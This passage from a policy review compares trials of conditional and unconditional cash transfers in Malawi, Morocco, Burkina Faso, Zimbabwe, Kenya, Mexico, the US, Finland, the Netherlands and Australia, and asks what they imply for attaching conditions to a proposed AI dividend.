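| Ever pregnant | 24.7% | −6.7 points (−11.4 to −2.0) | +2.9 points (−2.4 to 8.2) |

Unconditional cash reduced marriage by 44 percent and pregnancy by 27 percent. Conditional cash had no clear effect on either. This is surprising because the condition kept more girls in school, and girls in school rarely marry.

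The girls who left school account for this result. In early 2010, about half of the out-of-school girls in both the conditional group and the group without payments had married, compared with only a quarter in the unconditional group. A girl who left school lost her payments under the conditional programme but could keep collecting them under the unconditional one. On average, girls in the conditional group received 14.1 of 20 possible payments and those in the unconditional group 17.9.

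The condition prevented some marriages by keeping girls in school, but too few for the trial to detect. It lowered the share of girls out of school in early 2010 by about 6 percentage points. Girls who had left school were about 50 points more likely to be married, so the expected fall in marriage was only about 3 points. Nearly a third of girls would have left school with either kind of payment, and only the unconditional money could affect whether they married.

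Comparing only the girls who left school is weaker evidence than comparing whole groups, because the payments may have affected who left. But other results also suggest that money mattered. Each additional dollar a month for parents in the unconditional group lowered a girl's chance of marrying by 1.7 percentage points. About a quarter of the girls who were sexually active at the start of the trial said they had begun their relationship because they needed the man's help or wanted gifts or money.

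In Zomba, the break-even rule's loss when someone goes unpaid (*L*) would therefore have to include earlier marriages and pregnancies. Among girls aged 16 and over, the conditional group had no advantage in English, and the unconditional group's advantage in delaying marriage was larger than among younger girls.

### HIV

The researchers tested for HIV in 104 of the areas 18 months into the study, according to *Cash transfers and HIV/HSV-2 prevalence*. Among the schoolgirls, 1.2 percent of those offered cash of either kind had HIV, against 3.0 percent of those offered none. *Cash transfers targeting adolescent wellbeing* reports figures of 0.7 and 3.0 percent for genital herpes. *Cash transfers to enhance TB control* notes that the reduction in HIV appeared both with and without the schooling condition. Girls offered cash had sex less often and had fewer partners who were much older, but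 they were no less likely to have unprotected sex, according to *Spillover HIV prevention effects of a cash transfer trial in East Zimbabwe*.

These results are fragile. Nobody tested the girls before the payments began, so some infections may have been older than the programme, and rates of 1 to 3 percent mean very few cases. *Cash transfers for HIV prevention*, a systematic review, puts the odds of infection with cash at 0.36 times the odds without it, with a range of 0.14 to 0.91. It also describes a South African trial in which cash conditional on school attendance did not reduce new infections.

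Later tests in Zomba make the result look weaker still. By the end of the programme, the conditional group's infection rate was almost the same as that of girls who received no payments. The unconditional group's rate was about half as high, but the difference was only at the edge of statistical significance. Two years later, neither group's rate differed from that of the girls who received no payments. The HIV results therefore give little reason to prefer either kind of payment.

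### After the payments ended

In *When the Money Runs Out*, Baird, McIntosh and Özler (2019) followed up the same young women in 2012, more than two years after the last payment. Marriages and pregnancies in the unconditional group had jumped as soon as the money stopped. By 2012, about 40 percent of these women had married and half had been pregnant, about the same as among women who had received nothing. The estimated difference in marriage is imprecise, ranging from 10 percentage points lower to 8 points higher, so the jump is better evidence of a rebound than the final comparison. Women in the unconditional group who had married did so about half a year later, on average, than married women who had received nothing.

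The unconditional payments may have had one lasting benefit. Children born to unconditional recipients during the programme were taller for their age, by about half a standard deviation after adjusting for which women had become mothers. Baird and colleagues call this result suggestive, because the cash also changed who had children and when.

The conditional group's gains faded as well. By 2012, the women in this group who had been in school at the start had no clear lead in grades completed over women without payments, and they did no better on a test of practical skills such as following fertilizer instructions and giving correct change. The payments could not have raised primary-school completion much, since 88 percent of the women without payments had finished it.

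Only girls who had already left school when the trial began made lasting gains. *What happens once the intervention ends?* (Baird, Chirwa and colleagues, 2015) reports that after one year, 61 percent of those offered conditional cash said they had returned to school, compared with 17 percent of those without an offer. By 2012, the girls offered conditional cash had completed 0.6 more grades on average, were 11 percentage points less likely to have married, and had 0.15 fewer children. But they did not earn more, were no less likely to have HIV, and scored no higher on an index of empowerment.

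The researchers gave no unconditional cash to girls who were already out of school, so this result shows the combined effect of money and a condition, as Mexico's Progresa trial did. Nobody knows how many of the girls would have returned for the money alone.

Few women in Zomba have formal jobs, which may be why more schooling did not raise earnings. Baird and colleagues conclude that the case for using conditions to encourage education may be weak where people have few ways to earn an income.

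The rebound in the unconditional group matters less for a permanent dividend than for a two-year programme, because the payments would continue and their protective effect might too. The trial was too short to test this.

### Reimão's replication

Reimão (2019), in *Cash and change*, reran the original analysis on the researchers' cleaned data and got nearly the same results. Reimão then rebuilt the data from household surveys in a public World Bank archive and confirmed that unconditional cash had reduced marriage by 7.6 percentage points and pregnancy by 6.9 points.

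The archive did not include the teachers' reports, attendance registers or test scores. Reimão asked the original researchers for them but had not received them when the study was finished. Without them, Reimão could not check the condition's advantage in schooling, or whether girls who had left school accounted for the fall in marriages. In the girls' own reports, unconditional cash looked better for schooling too, so the case for the condition depends on the school records.

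Reimão also examined the bonus for secondary-school households, which went to 47 percent of unconditional families and roughly doubled what their parents received. The bonus cannot fully explain why unconditional cash reduced marriage and pregnancy, because it also did so among girls who were in primary school when the trial began, and few of their families got the bonus.

Two other points cast doubt on the income explanation. In areas with unconditional offers, marriage and pregnancy also fell among schoolgirls who received no money, and Reimão could not statistically distinguish these effects from the effect on recipients. And because only unmarried girls could join, some families may have delayed a wedding for fear that it would end the payments. Baird and colleagues found no sign of this fear in their interviews, but it would fit the jump in marriages after the money stopped. If enough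 families had this fear, the "unconditional" payment worked partly as a condition against marriage.

### A floor and a top-up

The effect on marriage may not carry over to other places. Baird and colleagues warn that in Bangladesh, where the bride's family pays a dowry, unconditional cash could have no effect on when girls marry, or could even lead them to marry sooner. In Zomba, though, the condition improved schooling, the behaviour it targeted, and girls who left school anyway did not receive money that might have helped them avoid an early marriage.

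Baird and colleagues suggest giving adolescent girls a basic unconditional payment, and extra money to those who stay in school. No group in Zomba received that combination. The extra amount might not need to be large, since $5 a month was enough to produce the conditional programme's full effect on enrolment. But the girls in that programme had no unconditional payment to fall back on if they missed school.

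## Trials of conditions in Morocco, Burkina Faso, Zimbabwe and Kenya

The unconditional cash in Zomba was unintentionally a little like a labelled transfer. A trial in Morocco that began in the same year compared labelled transfers with transfers that had an enforced condition.

### A label instead of a rule in Morocco

More than 90 percent of children in rural Morocco started primary school, but about 40 percent dropped out before completing it. The Ministry of Education planned to pay parents if their children attended. *Turning a Shove into a Nudge* (Benhassine, Devoto and colleagues, 2015) tested this programme, called Tayssir, against a labelled transfer of the same size.

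A lottery assigned 320 rural school sectors, each with a main primary school and several satellite schools, to different groups. Floods cut off two sectors, which left 80 with labelled payments, 179 with conditional payments and 59 with none. Parents received $8 to $13 a month for each child, depending on age, and the average household could receive payments worth about 5 percent of its monthly consumption. The money went to mothers in half of the paid sectors and to fathers in the other half, which made almost no difference. The researchers tracked more than 44,000 pupils, partly through surprise visits to schools, and surveyed over 4,000 households.

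In the conditional sectors, a child who missed school more than four times in a month earned nothing for that month. Headmasters and teachers reported absences to a provincial office, and a central team at the ministry calculated each family's payment. This took so long that the ministry made the first payment to everyone without checking. In the labelled sectors, families kept the money whatever the child did afterwards. But a parent had to sign the child up with the headmaster every year at the school, where flyers described a programme against dropping out. Headmasters usually enrolled the child in a class at the same time, so even the labelled transfer had a small requirement at the start.

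After two years, 73.7 percent of children in the sectors without payments were attending school. Labelled payments to fathers raised attendance by 7.4 percentage points, and conditional payments to fathers by 5.5. The gap between labelled and conditional payments is small but unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.01). It came mostly from children who had left school before the trial. About 15 percent of them were back in school in the sectors without payments, compared with 27 percent with labelled payments to fathers and 21 percent with conditional ones. Among younger pupils who were in school at the start, either kind of payment cut the dropout rate from 7.6 percent to about 2.5 percent. Under the break-even rule, a condition that lowers compliance cannot be worthwhile, however much society values schooling.

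The trial is a weak test of enforcement, though, because few parents knew about the rule. At the end of the second year, 15 percent of parents in the conditional sectors thought the money depended on attendance, compared with 12 percent in the labelled sectors. Few had reason to find out, because enrolled pupils missed only about one day a month even without payments, and the average household in the conditional sectors broke the four-absence limit in at most one month in 16.

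Teachers understood the rule much better than parents, and Benhassine and colleagues suspect this is why fewer dropouts returned to school in the conditional sectors. A teacher who expected a child to miss many days may not have bothered to sign that child up. If so, the condition excluded some children before anyone checked their attendance.

The label seems to have worked because parents took the ministry's interest as a sign that school was worthwhile. Parents in the paid sectors expected schooling to raise a girl's later income by more, and they rated their local school more highly although the programme had not improved it. Fewer children dropped out for lack of interest in school. No group in Morocco received cash without a label, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the label from that of the money. A label on an adult's dividend might do less, because most adults already know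 that the government wants them to work or train.

The labelled version cost $10 per child a year to administer, against $13 for the conditional version. But labelled payments went to everyone who had signed up, so the total costs were nearly equal, at $99 for the labelled version and $98 for the conditional one. An additional year of schooling cost about $4,200 with the label and $4,000 with the condition. The label therefore saves money only if the payments themselves do not count as a cost. Leaving them out is reasonable for a programme meant to help poor families, but less useful to a finance ministry with a fixed budget.

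### Burkina Faso and the children parents kept at home

In Burkina Faso, many more children were out of school than in Morocco, and the unconditional money was not labelled as support for education. *Cash Transfers and Child Schooling* (Akresh, de Walque and Kazianga, 2013) reports on a trial that ran from 2008 to 2010 in 75 villages in Nahouri, a province of subsistence farmers. A lottery assigned 15 villages to receive no payments and the other 60 to receive conditional or unconditional cash, paid to mothers in some villages and fathers in others. A second lottery in each of the 60 villages decided which poor households would be paid. The researchers interviewed about 540 paid households for each of the four combinations of condition and recipient, and 615 households in the villages without payments.

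Parents received $17.60 a year for a child aged 7 to 10 and $35.20 for a child aged 11 to 15, in quarterly instalments. A village committee handed out the money away from the school and gave no instructions about how to spend it. In the conditional villages, parents were paid only if the child was enrolled and attended more than 90 percent of the time. Teachers recorded attendance in a booklet for each child, and trained villagers compared a fifth of the booklets with the school registers. The share of households collecting any money in these villages fell from 99 to 85 percent during the first school year, so the committees probably refused some households.

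At the start, 49 percent of children aged 7 to 15 were enrolled according to the registers, and 66 percent according to their parents. Enrolled children attended 98 percent of the time, so the condition could do little to raise attendance and mattered mainly for enrolment. Only about a quarter of households enrolled all their children. The others tended to choose boys over girls, children aged 9 to 13 over younger ones, and children who did well on a picture-based reasoning test over those who did badly.

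The first payments came about two months after the school year had started, too late to pay the school fees, and had no effect on enrolment that year. In the second year, conditional and unconditional cash each raised boys' enrolment by about 11 percentage points. Girls' enrolment rose by 9.2 points with conditional cash but showed no clear change with unconditional cash. Among children with low reasoning scores, enrolment rose by 17.4 points with the condition and 9.2 points without it, while among children with high scores it rose by about the same amount with either. The condition also made more difference for children aged 7 and 8 and for those who had been out of school.

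Families with unconditional money apparently used it to enrol more of the children they already favoured. Families with conditional money lost a payment for each child they kept at home, including a daughter or a son they thought was slow. A condition on parents is easiest to justify in cases like this.

The evidence is weaker for all children together. The school registers show no clear difference between conditional and unconditional cash, although parents' own reports favour the condition. Benhassine and colleagues also question the registers, which nobody verified with surprise visits. Teachers in the conditional villages may have covered for weak pupils to keep their families from losing money, and comparing a booklet with a false register would not have exposed this. Such leniency would make the condition look most effective for the same children who seemed to gain most from it.

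Akresh and colleagues calculate that each additional enrolled child required $89 in conditional payments or $194 in unconditional ones. Including administrative costs, unconditional payments were still about 1.7 times as expensive per additional child. But village volunteers did much of the checking, and a national agency could not rely on volunteers. The calculation also counts money given to families who did not change their behaviour only as a cost, even though all of them were poor.

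Neither trial found that additional schooling taught children much. In Morocco, scores on a simple arithmetic test rose slightly with labelled payments, but the gain could be due to chance. In Burkina Faso, neither conditional nor unconditional cash clearly improved mathematics results or school grades. The only gain was in French reading, and only with conditional payments. A government that pays for attendance may raise attendance without improving learning much, and a dividend that requires hours on a training course carries the same risk.

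### Clinic visits and birth certificates

The programme in Burkina Faso also covered younger children, whose families received about $9 a year for each. In the conditional villages, parents had to take the child to a clinic every quarter for a growth check. In *Alternative Cash Transfer Delivery Mechanisms* (Akresh, de Walque and Kazianga, 2016), children under five in the conditional group made 0.43 more routine visits a year than children without payments, who made about 0.9. The unconditional group made 0.08 fewer visits than children without payments, which is not a statistically significant difference. The difference between conditional and unconditional cash is statistically significant (*p* = 0.002).

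Half of the villages were within two kilometres of a clinic, so money for transport was probably not the main obstacle. A check-up for a healthy child brings parents no visible benefit, and more income gave them no new reason to go. The conditional group still averaged only about 1.3 visits a year, although the rule required one every quarter. Parents may have forgotten visits by the time of the interview, or clinic staff may have signed booklets too readily. The researchers asked about routine visits only in the last survey, so they could not confirm that the groups started out equal on this measure, though they were similar in other respects.

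Robertson and colleagues (2013) reported in *The Lancet* on a trial of 4,043 households with children in eastern Zimbabwe. Each household was very poor, was headed by a child, or cared for an orphan or for someone disabled or chronically ill. A lottery assigned whole communities to conditional cash, unconditional cash or no cash. Households in the two cash groups received $18 a month plus $4 for each child. The conditional group had to meet three conditions for its children, who needed a birth certificate, up-to-date vaccinations and at least 80 percent attendance at school. The table shows the changes relative to the group without payments, in percentage points, with 95 percent ranges.

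| Share of children | Unconditional cash | Conditional cash |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 0–4 with a birth certificate | +1.5 (−7.1 to 10.1) | +16.4 (7.8 to 25.0) |
| Aged 0–4 with complete vaccinations | +3.1 (−3.8 to 9.9) | +1.8 (−5.0 to 8.7) |
| Aged 6–12 attending at least 80 percent of the time | +7.2 (0.8 to 13.7) | +7.6 (1.2 to 14.1) |

The condition accounted for nearly all of the rise in birth certificates. The trial detected no effect of the condition on vaccination or attendance, but the ranges are wide, so it could have missed a change of several points in either. Parents only have to obtain a birth certificate once, and officials can easily check it. Those who had put off the paperwork needed a reason to do it more than they needed money. Sending a child to school costs money all year, and the cash was enough for that without a condition.

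A dividend could have conditions of the same kind, such as filing a tax return or registering an address. These would be much easier to meet and check than a requirement to work 20 hours a week, and a person who failed once could correct the mistake.

### Fines in Kenya

Kenya's government pays poor households that care for orphans and other vulnerable children. At the time of the study, the payment was 1,500 shillings a month, about $20. All recipients received guidance on spending the money for the children's benefit, including on school and health care. In some areas, officials also monitored households and deducted fines from the payments of those that broke the rules. In *A fine predicament*, Heinrich and Knowles (2020) found little difference in outcomes between the two versions, even though about a third of the households under the enforced version had paid a fine.

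The poorest households fared worse under the enforced version. The researchers write in GlobalDev that fines fell disproportionately on very poor households. Among the poorest households, those in the enforced group spent significantly less on non-food items than those that received only guidance. Families seem to have protected their food budget and cut back elsewhere. In terms of the break-even rule, the fines caused a loss among the people for whom money mattered most, and *c* − *u* was close to zero.

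The evidence on conditions from Kenya is less reliable than that from the other three countries. Researchers randomly chose two locations in each of seven districts to receive the programme, but the official evaluation, *Kenya CT-OVC Programme* (2010), records that the programme "decided to impose conditions with penalties" in three districts and one part of Nairobi. The comparison therefore depends on a few places that may have differed in other ways, such as the quality of their schools. Oxford Policy Management's *Evaluating cash transfers for orphans and vulnerable children, Kenya* also concluded that communication and the operation of penalties needed strengthening. If people don't know what they must do to avoid a fine, it reduces their payment without working as an incentive.

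Conditions may do harm beyond the loss of money. Wollburg, Steinert and colleagues (2023) pooled trials in *Do cash transfers alleviate common mental disorders in low- and middle-income countries* and found that cash can reduce depression and anxiety. They caution that conditions might harm mental health, but consider the evidence too thin for a firm conclusion.

### Paying people to travel for work

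Most of these trials concern parents and children. An experiment in rural Indonesia was closer to a work condition because it paid people to migrate for seasonal work. Such a payment can help someone who would earn more in a city but cannot afford the journey. Bryan and colleagues varied the amount and found that results got worse once it exceeded the cost of travel.

Their explanation is that a larger payment attracts people for whom the trip is a bad idea. Suppose the journey costs $30 and a worker would earn $20 less in the city than at home. A $30 payment would cover the journey but leave the worker $20 worse off, so the worker would stay home. A $60 payment would leave the worker $10 better off, so the worker would go, even though the trip destroys $50 of value (the fare plus the lost earnings). Bryan and colleagues conclude that unconditional cash may be better than conditional cash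 when the amounts are large. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that a generous dividend will make a work condition effective.

### What the pooled studies add

Reviews of many programmes can include countries where nobody has directly compared conditional and unconditional transfers. Baird, Ferreira and colleagues (2013) combined 35 studies in *Relative Effectiveness of Conditional and Unconditional Cash Transfers for Schooling Outcomes*. Both kinds of programme raised enrolment. Conditional programmes raised it somewhat more on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Effects on learning were small at best.

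The reviewers suspected that sorting programmes into conditional and unconditional obscured differences within each group. As they explained on a World Bank blog, Honduras's "conditional" programme required little more than enrolment. Ecuador's "unconditional" programme had begun as a conditional one, and the government had advertised it that way and run campaigns about the value of education, but it never monitored attendance. The reviewers therefore sorted the programmes by how strictly officials enforced a schooling condition, and found a clearer pattern. Programmes with no schooling condition, or with one that officials hardly enforced, raised the odds of enrolment by 18 to 25 percent. Those that monitored compliance and penalised families who broke the rule raised the odds by 60 percent.

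The odds of enrolment are the number of children enrolled for each child who is not. If 80 percent of children are enrolled, the odds are 4 to 1. Raising the odds by 18 to 25 percent brings enrolment to about 83 percent, and raising them by 60 percent brings it to about 86 percent. So where most children already go to school, strict enforcement would add 3 or 4 percentage points to enrolment, close to the 5 points the condition added in Zomba.

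However, governments were not randomly assigned to enforce their rules. A government that can check attendance in thousands of schools may also run better schools or pay families more reliably. The 60 percent figure also includes the effect of the money, and the programmes paid different amounts. The direct trials are better evidence of what a condition adds, but there are few of them and their results conflict.

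Newer reviews concentrate on unconditional cash. *Unconditional cash transfers and child schooling* (2024) combines 38 studies of 22 programmes in 18 countries and finds gains in enrolment and attendance. The effect on enrolment was larger for secondary-school pupils and in countries with lower wages, but did not clearly depend on the size of the payment. Crosta, Karlan and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Cash Transfers*, cover 72 programmes and find that the money raised school enrolment, income and, on average, the amount people worked. Neither review measures what a condition would have added, but both make it harder to argue that people waste unconditional cash, and they raise the value of *u* that a defender of conditions has to beat.

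### Where a condition adds most

A condition tends to add more when fewer people would have complied without it. In Burkina Faso, where half of the children were out of school, the condition brought in girls and weaker pupils whom cash alone did not reach. In Morocco, pupils already attended so regularly that the four-absence limit hardly ever applied. Mexico's Progresa provides similar evidence because administrative problems led to some families receiving the money without the condition. Benhassine and colleagues report that de Brauw and Hoddinott used this group to show that the condition made no difference to primary schooling, which nearly all children attended, but did affect whether they went on to secondary school.

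It also helps if the behaviour is easy to observe. The largest added effect of conditions in any of these trials was the rise in Zimbabwean birth certificates, and the clearest in Burkina Faso was on clinic visits, which a nurse could stamp in a booklet. Learning is much harder to observe, and none of these programmes made payments depend on it. For an AI dividend, payroll records could confirm that someone has a job, but nobody keeps similar records of whether a person is caring well for a parent or making a serious effort to retrain.

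Enforcement is the third influence, but the evidence for it is less consistent. Strict programmes did better in the pooled studies. Benhassine and colleagues cite a study in Brazil by Kaufmann, La Ferrara and Brollo, which found that children attended school more after their family received a formal warning, and more still after it lost money. But Kenya's programme fined a third of households with no clear improvement. Enforcement may have worked better in Brazil because families learned from the warning what they had to change before the penalties grew. Monthly checks may also explain why a condition worked in Zomba even though most of the girls there would have stayed in school anyway.

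Where few people already do what a condition requires, the condition can change their behaviour only if they are able to comply. Every village in the Burkina Faso trial had a primary school, so parents who wanted the money could enrol a child at the start of the next school year. People who have lost their jobs to AI might be unable to find other work, so a work condition could have little added effect even where many people are unemployed.

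### When Mexico ended its programme

In 2019, Mexico suddenly ended Prospera, the cash transfer programme originally called Progresa. It had reached about 7 million households, according to the Maryland Population Research Center's *How Ending a Conditional Cash Transfer Program Impacts Children's School Enrollment*. *Rolling Back Progresa* (Marquez-Padilla, Parker and Vogl, 2025) compared areas where many families had received the payments with areas where few had, before and after the programme ended. If schooling would otherwise have followed the same trend in both kinds of area, any additional change in the areas with many recipients is the effect of losing the programme.

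Among boys of high-school age in the areas with many recipients, enrolment fell by 12 percentage points and employment rose by 8. The effect on girls was smaller. Many of the boys went into industries that pay recent dropouts well but older workers relatively badly. They may have needed the money at once or given too little weight to their later earnings.

*Rolling Back Progresa* also shows that ending the programme changed enrolment by more than starting it had. The largest effects had moved from children of middle-school age to those of high-school age. After two decades, many older boys still depended on the payments to stay in school.

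The government ended the payments and the conditions at the same time, and the areas that lost most were not chosen at random. Areas with many recipients were poorer, so another change affecting poor areas at the time could explain part of the result. The fall in enrolment combines an income effect and a price effect. Bergstrom and Dodds separated the two only for the programme's early years, when the children most affected were younger. It is unknown how many of these boys would have stayed in school if the government had dropped the conditions and kept paying.

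## Trials in rich countries of work, training and schooling conditions

Most of the conditions proposed for an AI dividend would apply to adults in rich countries. None of the main trials there had Zomba's three groups, but several gave everyone the same benefit and required only some people to work, train or look for a job. Any difference between the groups came from the requirement and any help or extra money officials provided with it.

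### Work requirements for American single parents

In the early 1990s, the National Evaluation of Welfare-to-Work Strategies used lotteries to test 11 programmes in seven places, from Atlanta to Portland, Oregon. Researchers followed more than 40,000 single parents, mostly mothers, for five years. Parents assigned to a programme had to look for work or attend classes, and officials reduced the welfare grant of anyone who refused. Parents in the control group could receive the same grant without doing either, but they had no access to the programmes' job clubs or classes.

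Most programmes got people into work sooner. The Congressional Research Service's *Research Evidence on the Impact of Work Requirements in Need-Tested Programs* reports the largest early gain in Riverside, California, where parents who had no high-school diploma and had to look for work first were soon almost 17 percentage points more likely to have a job than the control group. Portland had the best results over the full five years, with people spending 21 percent more time employed and earning about $5,000 more each.

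Much of the control group later found work too. Between 66 and 88 percent, depending on the site, had a job at some point in the five years. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning think tank, looked at eight American programmes that had raised employment at first. In five of them, people without a requirement were at least as likely to be working by the fifth year as people with one.

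Average incomes hardly changed, because higher earnings came with lower welfare payments. In *The Effects of Work Requirements*, a Congressional Budget Office working paper, Falk (2023) reaches the same conclusion about the experiments of the 1990s and adds that work requirements in other American programmes have since had little effect on employment. The earlier programmes combined the requirement with job clubs, classes and help with child care, at a cost of roughly $3,000 to $4,000 per person over five years, so their results may not apply to a work requirement without such support.

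These results would only partly carry over to a universal dividend. A mother on welfare lost much of her grant if she took a job, and the requirement partly offset that reason not to work. A dividend that everyone keeps at any wage would not discourage work in this way, so a requirement would have less to correct. But people who took a job because of the requirement would keep both the wage and the dividend, so their incomes could rise. Minnesota tried something similar by letting parents who found work keep part of their welfare for longer. Employment and incomes both rose, but the number of families receiving benefits did not fall.

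### Finland lifts the duty to look for work

In January 2017, Finland's Social Insurance Institution began paying €560 a month, tax-free, to 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58. It chose them at random from about 175,000 people on the minimum unemployment benefit, and the rest formed the control group. The law made participation compulsory, so the results do not depend on who volunteered. The payment roughly equalled the ordinary benefit after tax. For two years, recipients did not have to look for work, and they kept the money if they found a job.

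Finland's basic income experiment removed a condition and raised the reward for work at the same time. Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen (2021), in *Removing Welfare Traps*, calculate that an average person in the control group who took a job at €2,000 a month lost 66 percent of the wage to taxes and lower benefits, and so ended up about €690 a month better off. A basic income recipient who took the same job lost 43 percent and ended up about €1,150 better off.

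The table shows yearly averages for the control group and the change for basic income recipients, with 95 percent confidence intervals. Most of these intervals were calculated from the published standard errors. Job programmes include training, work practice and subsidised jobs.

| Outcome | Control, 2017 | Change, 2017 | Control, 2018 | Change, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days in employment | 49 | +1.5 (−2.3 to 5.4) | 77 | +6.6 (1.3 to 11.9) |
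| Earnings | €4,251 | +€9 (−€276 to €294) | €6,715 | +€295 (−€117 to €707) |
| Days in job programmes | 110 | −12.5 (−17.9 to −7.1) | 96 | −15.9 (−21.2 to −10.6) |
| Made an employment plan | 70% | −5.0 points (−7.0 to −3.0) | 65% | −5.8 points (−8.0 to −3.6) |

In the first year, the basic income made no clear difference to employment. The gain in the second year is hard to interpret because the government introduced an "activation model" in January 2018 that mainly affected the control group. Unemployed people lost 4.65 percent of their benefit for three months if they had neither worked at least 18 hours nor spent five days in a job programme in the previous three months. The cut applied to the control group's whole benefit, but only to the small supplements that some basic income recipients claimed.

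The gap widened, although such a rule might be expected to narrow it by pushing the control group into work. Verho and colleagues suggest that publicity around the reform may have had more effect on basic income recipients, who had more to gain from a job. People in the control group could also satisfy the rule by attending a programme instead of working.

The amount of work may not have changed in 2017 because two effects cancelled out, with some people working less because nobody was checking on them and others working more because work paid better. Verho and colleagues doubt this, because most recipients kept using the employment service as if the duties still applied. Two-thirds agreed an employment plan with a caseworker in the first year. But 42 percent of recipients had children and had previously received more than €560, and they could claim the difference only if they followed the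 ordinary rules, so the trial never fully removed the condition for them.

Verho and colleagues compare Finland with Canada's Self-Sufficiency Project, a 1990s trial that gave a generous, temporary supplement to people who left welfare for full-time work. If the Finns had responded to money as strongly as the Canadians did, employment would have risen by about 25 percent, far outside the range for 2017. Many of the Finns had been out of work for a long time, and a third had only a basic education. The Finnish payment also improved their incentives most at wages they may have been unable to get.

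According to the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Results of the basic income experiment* (2020), recipients also reported in a survey that they were more satisfied with their lives than the control group, had less mental strain and loneliness, and trusted other people and institutions more. Some told interviewers that the money had let them volunteer or care for relatives. The survey is weaker evidence than the employment registers because only 31 percent of recipients and 20 percent of the control group answered it, and those who answered may have differed from those who did not.

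### Three alternatives in Dutch cities

Dutch municipalities tried to test the duties attached to social assistance separately from the money. From late 2017, more than 5,000 recipients took part in local trials, according to the Technequality research project. The normal rules require recipients to apply for jobs and accept any offer. Some participants were exempt from these duties, some received more intensive help, and some could keep more of what they earned. The control groups stayed under the normal rules.

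The official evaluation covered six municipalities. De Boer, Bolhaar and colleagues (2020) report in *Evaluation experiments for social assistance benefit recipients* that the exemption had no statistically significant effect on how many people found work in any of them. Intensive help and the right to keep more earnings did not increase full-time work in any municipality either, and part-time work rose only in Utrecht. After 16 months there, 20 percent of those with extra help and 19 percent of those who kept more earnings worked more than 12 hours a week, compared with 12 percent of the control group.

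Utrecht University's report on its own trial, *Better welfare benefits through more autonomy, positive attention and wider earning opportunities*, gives a more favourable account. It describes positive effects in all three treatment groups, including a better chance of a permanent contract for people with the exemption. But the trial had only 787 participants in four groups, and the researchers looked at many outcomes, so a few apparent gains could arise by chance.

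The trials were small, so the absence of significant effects does not prove that duties are useless. In Nijmegen and Tilburg, the groups already differed before the trials began. Some participants had probably faced little pressure to look for work even under the normal rules, so an exemption changed little for them. The participants were also volunteers. Still, these trials do not support the fear that people on benefits stop looking for work when the state no longer requires it.

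Nijmegen's results are relevant to a participation income, which would count study, care and volunteering. Under the normal Dutch rules, welfare recipients need permission for these activities because they could interfere with their job search. Betkó, Spierings and colleagues (2023), in *Fewer obligations for welfare recipients, more social and economic activities*, measured the hours people spent on schooling, volunteering, informal care and preparing to become self-employed. One group had no duties, and another only had to attend monthly group coaching. On average, neither group convincingly spent more time on these activities, but older people, people with a migration background and people with poor mental health did. A strict work condition may therefore reduce unpaid work somewhat, but in Nijmegen the effect was too small to show up in the average.

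### Compulsory training

Three of the American sites, Atlanta, Grand Rapids and Riverside, also used the lottery to compare two programmes, one that required parents to look for work first and one that required them to take classes first. Supporters of starting with classes expected that group to earn less at first, but later to get better jobs and earn more than the other group.

The education programmes never overtook the job-search programmes. Over five years, parents without a high-school diploma earned about $900 to $1,900 less in the education programmes than in the job-search programmes, although the difference was clear only in Grand Rapids and in the average across the three sites. Parents with a diploma did about equally well in both. The education programmes cost 40 to 90 percent more to run, and fewer than a quarter of the parents who lacked a diploma obtained one or its equivalent.

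Younger parents gained more. Freedman (2003), in *Pursuing Economic Security for Young Adults*, studied 7,799 parents aged 20 to 24. Among those without a diploma, education programmes raised the share who obtained a diploma or equivalent certificate by 22 percentage points. Four of the seven education programmes raised young parents' earnings by $600 to $900 a year, and the other three had little or no effect. Freedman could not explain these results by differences in how the sites ran their programmes, so a government could not simply copy the successful ones.

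Freedman reports that a high percentage of young parents in the control group enrolled in education or training without being required to, so the education programmes raised participation only modestly. In the break-even rule, this means *u* was already high. The compulsory classes also often did not match what people wanted. In surveys taken before the lottery at four sites, the most common preference was to go to school to learn a job skill, but the programmes mostly assigned people to basic reading and mathematics or to preparation for a school-leaving certificate.

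Results from Finland suggest that a training condition might not need the threat of losing the whole payment. People on the basic income could skip job programmes without losing any of it, yet in 2017 they spent only 11 percent fewer days in them than the control group did. Verho and colleagues attribute this to small daily supplements and expense payments, which added about 14 percent to the benefits of people who attended. Finland had in effect, without intending to, combined an unconditional payment with a top-up for attendance. The researchers regard this as a warning, because people search less for work while they attend a programme and many programmes do little to help them get a job.

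All of this is weak evidence for attaching a training condition to an AI dividend. The American classes taught basic skills to single parents, most of them poor, in an economy that was creating jobs. Laid-off accountants or programmers who were required to retrain would already have qualifications, and might be looking for work in an economy that is losing jobs.

### Rewards in New York and threats in Australia

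From 2007 to 2010, New York City tried a Mexican-style programme called Family Rewards, which paid poor families for children's school attendance and results, preventive health care, and parents' work. The research organisation MDRC evaluated it in six of the city's poorest communities, with about 4,800 families and 11,000 children. The control group received no rewards, so the trial measured the combined effect of the money and the conditions, as Progresa's trial did.

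*Conditional Cash Transfers And Health Of Low-Income Families In The US* (Courtin, Muennig and colleagues) found a modest improvement in health insurance coverage and a large increase in preventive dental care. In *New findings on New York City's conditional cash transfer program* (2013), Riccio, who led the project at MDRC, called the overall effects more modest than hoped.

The rewards for work were particularly disappointing. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that parents' earnings from officially recorded jobs did not increase significantly. Among parents without a high-school diploma, the employment rate was 3 percentage points lower than in the control group, and they earned roughly $2,900 less. Cato attributes this to an income effect, because the programme's payments were large compared with the low wages these parents could expect.

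A family could collect the school and health rewards without anyone having a job, so those rewards could weaken the programme's incentive to work. A participation income could weaken the incentive in the same way, since people could qualify by studying or caring for others. Its supporters might not mind, but they could not promise that it would keep people in paid jobs.

A revised version, Family Rewards 2.0, covered 2,456 families in the Bronx and Memphis for about three years. Straight Talk on Evidence judged that officials had generally run it well, but that its effects were again largely disappointing.

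Under Australia's School Enrolment and Attendance Measure, officials in the Northern Territory could suspend the welfare payments of parents whose children missed too much school. A randomized trial in seven schools in the second half of 2016 assigned 448 pupils to the normal process and 448 matched pupils to a control group outside it. *School Enrolment and Attendance Measure Randomized Controlled Trial* (Goldstein and Hiscox, 2018) reports that about a third of the families in the first group received notice of a compulsory meeting, and about a fifth had one. Most families never came close to losing money, so the trial mainly tested letters and meetings.

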